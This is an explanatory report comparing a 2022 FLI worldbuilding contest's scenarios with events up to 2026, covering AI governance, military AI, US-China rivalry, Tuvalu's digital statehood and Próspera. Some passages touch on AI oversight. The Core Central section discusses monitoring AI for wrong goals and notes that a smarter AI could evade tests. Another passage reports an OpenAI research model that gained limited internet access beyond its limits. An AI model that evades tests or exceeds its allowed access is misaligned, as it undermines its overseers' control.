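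No alarm in 2026 was the kind of confession Yass imagined, though one in cryptography probably came closest. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government first. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

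This supports Yass's belief that officials respond to concrete evidence. But they responded publicly by protecting the networks, and the companies announced no pause in research in their statement. No global moratorium exists, though it is too early to judge that part of To Light, because Yass expected the decisive demonstration to come from a true AGI.

### Core Central

In Core Central, crises and a great deal of self-interest lead to world government. Early in the timeline, several scares about runaway AI push researchers to work on controlling and understanding these systems. Trading blocs in Europe, Africa and South America grow into closer political unions. AGI then arrives, with a design loosely based on the connections in the human brain. Its hub, also called Core Central, delegates work to smaller "cores" for particular regions or for areas such as health and education. John Burden,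 one of the authors, took the idea from octopuses, which have much of their nervous system in their arms.

Countries that use the cores in their administration become visibly better off, and their neighbours join to avoid falling behind. By 2043 every government uses them, and the timeline ends as countries prepare to vote on forming a single state. Burden told the Future of Life Institute that forming it would be a little like the European Union becoming a federation today, since most of the work would already be done. He was still unsure how he felt about the imbalance of power between countries that joined and those that had not.

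The team wanted only one AGI because two powerful ones might fight over small differences in their values, with humanity caught in the middle. About 10,000 people, along with parts of the AI system, work for a United Nations agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation. They watch for cores that develop the wrong goals, which Core Central would remove. They also use "intent analysis", which reveals how a system plans to reach its goal. In the interview, the team recognised that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions, and that it is hard to keep a system uncertain about tests if it is smarter than the testers.

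The agency can keep a well-behaved system from going wrong but cannot make a system well behaved in the first place. To produce such systems, the story depends on a vast increase in alignment funding from the late 2020s, which CSER's summary calls more important than the agency. It is too early to judge that claim.

The runaway scares have partly happened. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The incident was small, but the company responded as the Core Central team expected.

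International institutions have moved much less. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits followed in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi, but the Delhi meeting produced nothing like Wagner's accords. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect an AI system or order a company to change one.

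### Rules from companies and national governments

The three worlds rely mostly on international bodies, as does David Wood's timeline. In his answers to FLI's questions, Wood explained that a "Global AGI safety project" keeps AGI under control. In reality, companies and individual governments acted first.

| Measure | First example | Closest match in the three worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | To Light: AI developers coordinate before governments join them |
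| Government institutes that test AI models | United Kingdom, November 2023 | Core Central: the UN agency, founded after AGI arrives |
| Binding law on general-purpose AI | European Union, 2024 | Peace Through Prophecy: the Delhi Accords of 2040 |
| Pauses by individual companies | OpenAI, 2026 | To Light: a worldwide moratorium |

A safety framework is a company's own statement of which AI abilities would be dangerous and what protections it will add when a model reaches them. Its main weakness is that the company judges itself, though outsiders now have somewhat more access. Anthropic gave six staff at the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The next month, METR said that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff are the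 nearest real equivalent to Core Central's inspectors, although Anthropic invited METR and can require narrow redactions.

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before the contest, so entrants needed no foresight to include it.

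The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a requirement that resembles the inspections in To Light. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

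The company pauses have been short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The following month, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Yass and Wagner both wanted agreements that covered everyone, because a delay at one company does little while its competitors carry on.

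### FLI's later campaigns

FLI has since campaigned for much longer pauses. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

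In October 2025 FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Some of the contest's worlds include similar restraints. Under the Delhi Accords, for example, the most advanced systems stay inside secure laboratories while researchers work on alignment.

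FLI also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. FLI has run another creative contest, with more than $100,000 in prizes. One of the top winners was a board game in which two players try to contain an AGI before it becomes uncontrollable, according to FLI's *Wrapping up 2025*.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also called for a long delay, with superintelligence put off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It wants to slow research, make laboratories disclose more and spread power among more companies and countries. Core Central's single AGI and the Delhi Accords' single Alignment Project would concentrate power instead.

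## War, rivalry and new kinds of state

A treaty like the Delhi Accords needs great powers that are at peace and willing to bargain. FLI's ground rules assumed these conditions by excluding major wars before 2045 and keeping the United States, the European Union and China in a steady, if uneasy, balance. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks before entries closed, but FLI did not change the rules.

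### No major wars

Going by their summaries and interviews, none of the winners made the invasion a turning point. Peace Through Prophecy places a near-war in the South China Sea, and Core Central has global standoffs involving lethal autonomous weapons. In Digital Nations, the main international crisis is rising sea levels.

David Wood submitted his timeline more than six weeks into the war, but it doesn't mention Ukraine. His answers to FLI's questions list four occasions in the 2020s when conflict erupted or nearly did, the earliest in 2024. He predicted that Russians would bring down their president in 2026 and that democracy would spread through Moscow's old sphere of influence, which may have been how he hoped the war would end.

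The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, counts deaths from wars, fighting between armed groups and attacks on civilians, which it calls organised violence. It recorded about 310,000 deaths in 2022, mostly in Ethiopia and Ukraine, the highest total since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It then recorded 154,000 in 2023 and nearly 160,000 in 2024. Wood had put all violent deaths in 2022, including homicides, at 590,000. The UN's crime office estimated 458,000 homicides for 2021, so if 2022 was similar, the true figure was well over 700,000.

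War also began in Sudan in April 2023 and in Gaza that October. Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

In the ordinary sense of "major war", the war in Ukraine broke FLI's rule before the contest closed. Most people would call it a major war, since it is the largest in Europe since 1945. UCDP uses a lower bar and counts any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year as a war, which gives 11 wars in 2024. FLI can't have meant that definition, because several conflicts already met it when FLI wrote the rule.

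FLI's rule excludes "major wars or other global catastrophes". The word "other" suggests a narrower meaning, in which a major war is one big enough to be a global catastrophe itself, such as a war between nuclear powers. This is probably the fairest reading. No such war has happened, so the rule has not been broken so far, with 19 years left to run.

### The United States, China and the European Union

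In October 2022, six months after entries closed, the US government barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. The controls made computing power scarcer in China, but Chinese companies still built strong models, such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

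The two governments then used trade against each other more openly. In April 2025 each raised its tariffs on the other's goods above 100%. That October China announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals whose supply it dominates and which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Three weeks later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a one-year truce, and China suspended the new controls. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the earlier rules had allowed, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

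On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

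In 2022 the United States was trying to keep AI technology from China, and by 2026 China also had AI technology that it wanted to keep at home. That supports FLI's assumption of a balance. Each country can hurt the other, which gave both a reason to accept the truce. Calling the balance "steady" is harder to defend, because the truce's terms have changed every few months.

The European Union is the weakest of the three in AI, and its relations with Washington have also become strained. In July 2025 it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. In January 2026 Trump threatened further tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. FLI seems to have imagined three independent powers of roughly similar weight, but in AI, at least, there are two.

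### Armies and AI

In Peace Through Prophecy, armed forces rush to build AI deeply into their operations. This has happened, and sooner than in the story, where concern about military AI grows in the 2030s.

The clearest example is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage. It is now a system, built largely by the software company Palantir, that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose and strike targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. During the Iran war, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

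One strike in that war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

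The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven suggested the school as a target or what the people who approved the strike had checked. An old map can lead to the same mistake without AI. But AI helps make it possible for an army to strike 1,000 targets in a day, which leaves little time to check each one.

The danger at Minab was different from the Flash Crash War in Peace Through Prophecy, which leaders on both sides defuse in time. It came from one side's speed, and nobody could reverse the result. No government has reported a crisis in which rival AI systems drove each other towards war, though the story doesn't have one until 2038.

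Core Central's standoffs over autonomous weapons have not happened either, though the weapons themselves are closer to reality. Russia and Ukraine both use some drones that can steer themselves towards a target after losing contact with their operator.

### Tonga and Tuvalu

The contest's most celebrated prediction is in Digital Nations. Rising seas force most Tongans to leave their islands, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a digital nation, a state that no longer depends on territory. Conrad Whitaker, who co-wrote the scenario, imagined that Tonga would still issue passports and have its own currency. Other communities then seek the same independence from territory, and by 2045 people can belong to several digital nations at once.

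In November 2022 Tuvalu, another Pacific country, announced that it would become the first digital nation. Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a ‘Digital Nation’ amid rising sea levels* (2026) puts Tuvalu's population at around 12,000 and says the sea may submerge the country within 100 years. Simon Kofe, then foreign minister, made the announcement in a video for COP27, that year's UN climate conference. He seemed to be standing on a beach until the camera drew back and showed that the island was a computer simulation.

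The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast called the Tonga story "incredibly prescient", and according to the episode's description, Tuvalu acted just months after the team wrote it. The entry was public before the announcement, since Wagner described its digital nations in his June 2022 guide to the finalists.

But Tuvalu's plan was older than the entry. Kofe's ministry launched its Future Now Project on 27 October 2021, more than five months before the contest closed. Two weeks later, Kofe explained in *Tuvalu’s Future Now Project* (2021) that "Building a digital nation" was one of its three main initiatives. He wanted a digital administrative system that would let the government move abroad and keep working if the land disappeared. Tuvalu would also digitise its historical documents and cultural records. Mothership (2022) noted at the time of the video that the initiative had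 been a year in the making.

The plan was still in the regional news when entries closed. In April 2022 Kofe gave a public lecture about it in Fiji, and *Future Now* (Magick, 2022), in the magazine Islands Business, listed "digital nationhood" as one of the plan's four parts.

The Digital Nations team said it had not heard of any of this and had learned about Tuvalu from FLI. That is easy to believe, because the proposal received little international attention before the video, according to *Digital Tuvalu* (Rothe, Boas and colleagues, 2024), a study of the plan and its history. The study also traces the idea back to 2011, when the legal scholar Maxine Burkett proposed "ex-situ nationhood", in which a government would keep its authority over a people scattered around the world and social media would help hold them together.

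### What Tuvalu has done since

A state normally needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the ability to deal with other states, as set out in the Montevideo Convention of 1933. Tuvalu has spent several years trying to make sure that it would keep the other three if it lost its territory.

In 2023 Tuvalu amended its constitution to say that the state will exist in perpetuity even if climate change takes its land. Tuvalu also asks any country that opens diplomatic relations with it to accept that its statehood is permanent and its maritime boundaries are fixed. Venezuela and St Kitts and Nevis had already done so by April 2022, Magick reported. The consulting firm Accenture, which built the simulated island, later said that nine countries had agreed to recognise a digital Tuvalu as sovereign, but Rothe and colleagues point out that the firm did not name them.

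The most concrete step was a treaty with Australia, the Falepili Union, which took effect in August 2024. Australia accepts that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other countries. In 2025 the applications for the first 280 places covered more than 8,000 people, most of Tuvalu's population.

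The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, said in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the elements of statehood. It also found that countries need not redraw their maritime boundaries as coastlines retreat. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, and "not necessarily" leaves room for argument, but Tuvalu could not reasonably have expected stronger support.

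The digital part has moved more slowly. In April 2026, the Permanent Mission of Tuvalu to the UN still described the digital nation as under development (*Digital Sovereignty and the Future of Nationhood*, 2026). Tuvalu's ambassador had just discussed the project at a conference in Dallas.

Some Tuvaluans dislike the idea. In 2023 the leader of the opposition said there was "absolutely no reason to believe that Tuvalu will disappear". Maina Talia, a climate campaigner who became a minister the following year, feared that other countries would take the plan to mean that letting Tuvalu drown was acceptable. Both raised a real problem with planning for the worst case, though the government is also trying to raise and extend the islands. Rothe and colleagues add that storing a country's services and culture online makes it dependent on foreign technology companies.

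### How much credit the entry earns

The United Nations has not recognised Tonga or any other country as a digital nation. Tonga was an odd choice, because it has about 100,000 people and some mountainous islands that the sea will not cover. The exact claim cannot be judged yet. The broader prediction, that rising seas would lead a Pacific country to turn to digital statehood, has partly come true. But Tuvalu had announced such a plan before the team submitted its entry, so the team deserves very little credit for foresight, though it does deserve some for reaching a good idea independently.

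The later steps in their story look less likely. The court's opinion helps Tuvalu survive as a state because it concerns states that already exist, so it doesn't help an online community that has never had territory. Tuvalu's plans also still depend on geography. The country earns much of its income from fishing licences, so it is trying to keep its rights over a fixed area of ocean. Whitaker expected the first digital nation to open the way for others, but governments can protect Tuvalu without recognising any new state.

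### Próspera

Peace Through Prophecy also imagines new kinds of state. By 2045 its world has charter cities across Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, each partly independent of the country around it and free to try new regulations. The example it names, Próspera, already exists on the Honduran island of Roatán. A 2013 Honduran law allowed such zones, and Próspera used it to set up its own regulations, taxes and system for settling disputes.

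Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones when she ran for president, took office in January 2022, the month the contest opened. Honduras's Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law in April, within a week of the deadline for entries. Próspera's company responded by filing an international arbitration claim for almost $11 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual output. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

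Próspera kept operating, and it argues that the original law and Honduras's investment treaties guarantee its status for decades. Its political prospects improved when Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026, because his party had created the zones, but his presidency does not undo the Supreme Court ruling.

The entry's description of Próspera was correct at the time, but there were already signs that the city's independence was in danger. It is too early to judge whether charter cities will spread. Próspera's experience suggests that investors will want better protection than a law that the next Congress can repeal, and that voters may object if a foreign company gets that protection.

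### Wood's other events

| Claim | Wood's year | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US midterms produce deadlock | 2022 | Republicans won the House and Democrats kept the Senate | Happened |
| A major stablecoin collapses, with wide repercussions | 2022 | TerraUSD collapsed in May | Happened |
| The G7 becomes the D16, a group of 16 leading democracies | 2023 | The G7 still has seven member countries | Did not happen |
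| South Korea starts a trial of a nationwide basic income | 2024 | A trial began in some rural counties in 2026 | Partly happened |
| An offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus | 2024 | No such attack | Did not happen |
| Iran and Israel fight a bitter cyber war | 2024 | They exchanged missiles as well as cyberattacks | Partly happened |
| Floods and storms kill tens of thousands in both North America and Europe | 2025 | Deaths were far lower | Did not happen |
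| A major geoengineering trial reflects sunlight from the stratosphere | 2025 | No major trial | Did not happen |
| The US president appoints a Secretary for the Future | 2025 | No such post | Did not happen |
| More US states adopt ranked-choice voting | 2025 | Voters in four states rejected it in 2024 | Did not happen |
| Russia's president falls from power | 2026 | Vladimir Putin remains in office | Did not happen |

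Wood's best prediction is the one about the stablecoin. TerraUSD was meant to hold its value at one dollar through an automatic exchange with a second cryptocurrency, Luna. When holders rushed to sell in May 2022, the mechanism created huge numbers of Luna and both collapsed, destroying about $40 billion in value. Several large crypto firms failed in the following months. Wood published his timeline just after the crash, but entries had closed a month earlier, so he could not have added the item to his entry with hindsight.

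South Korea's trial pays 150,000 won (about $100) a month to everyone living in the chosen counties, whatever their income. It is far from nationwide and came two years late.

Wood was right about the enemies and the year of the Iran–Israel conflict but too optimistic about the weapons. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, with more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel struck back. Hackers on both sides were also active, and in December 2023 a group with suspected links to Israel had disabled most of Iran's petrol stations. The two countries made no new commitments and fought again in 2025 and 2026, each time on a larger scale.

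Wood's timeline differs most from events in how governments respond to shocks. The wars brought no "never again" agreement. The stablecoin crash did slowly lead to new rules, from individual governments and the European Union. In July 2025, three years after the crash, the United States passed a law that requires issuers to hold safe assets against every coin. The crypto industry supported the law because it also made stablecoins more respectable.

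His data points were closer, mainly because he expected little change. He predicted that 38% of working-age Americans would be neither working nor looking for work in 2024. The official figure was a little over 37%, counting everyone aged 16 and over. For 2026 he predicted record greenhouse gas emissions of 59 billion tonnes. The UN's estimate for 2024 was 57.7 billion, also a record, so he may be nearly right.
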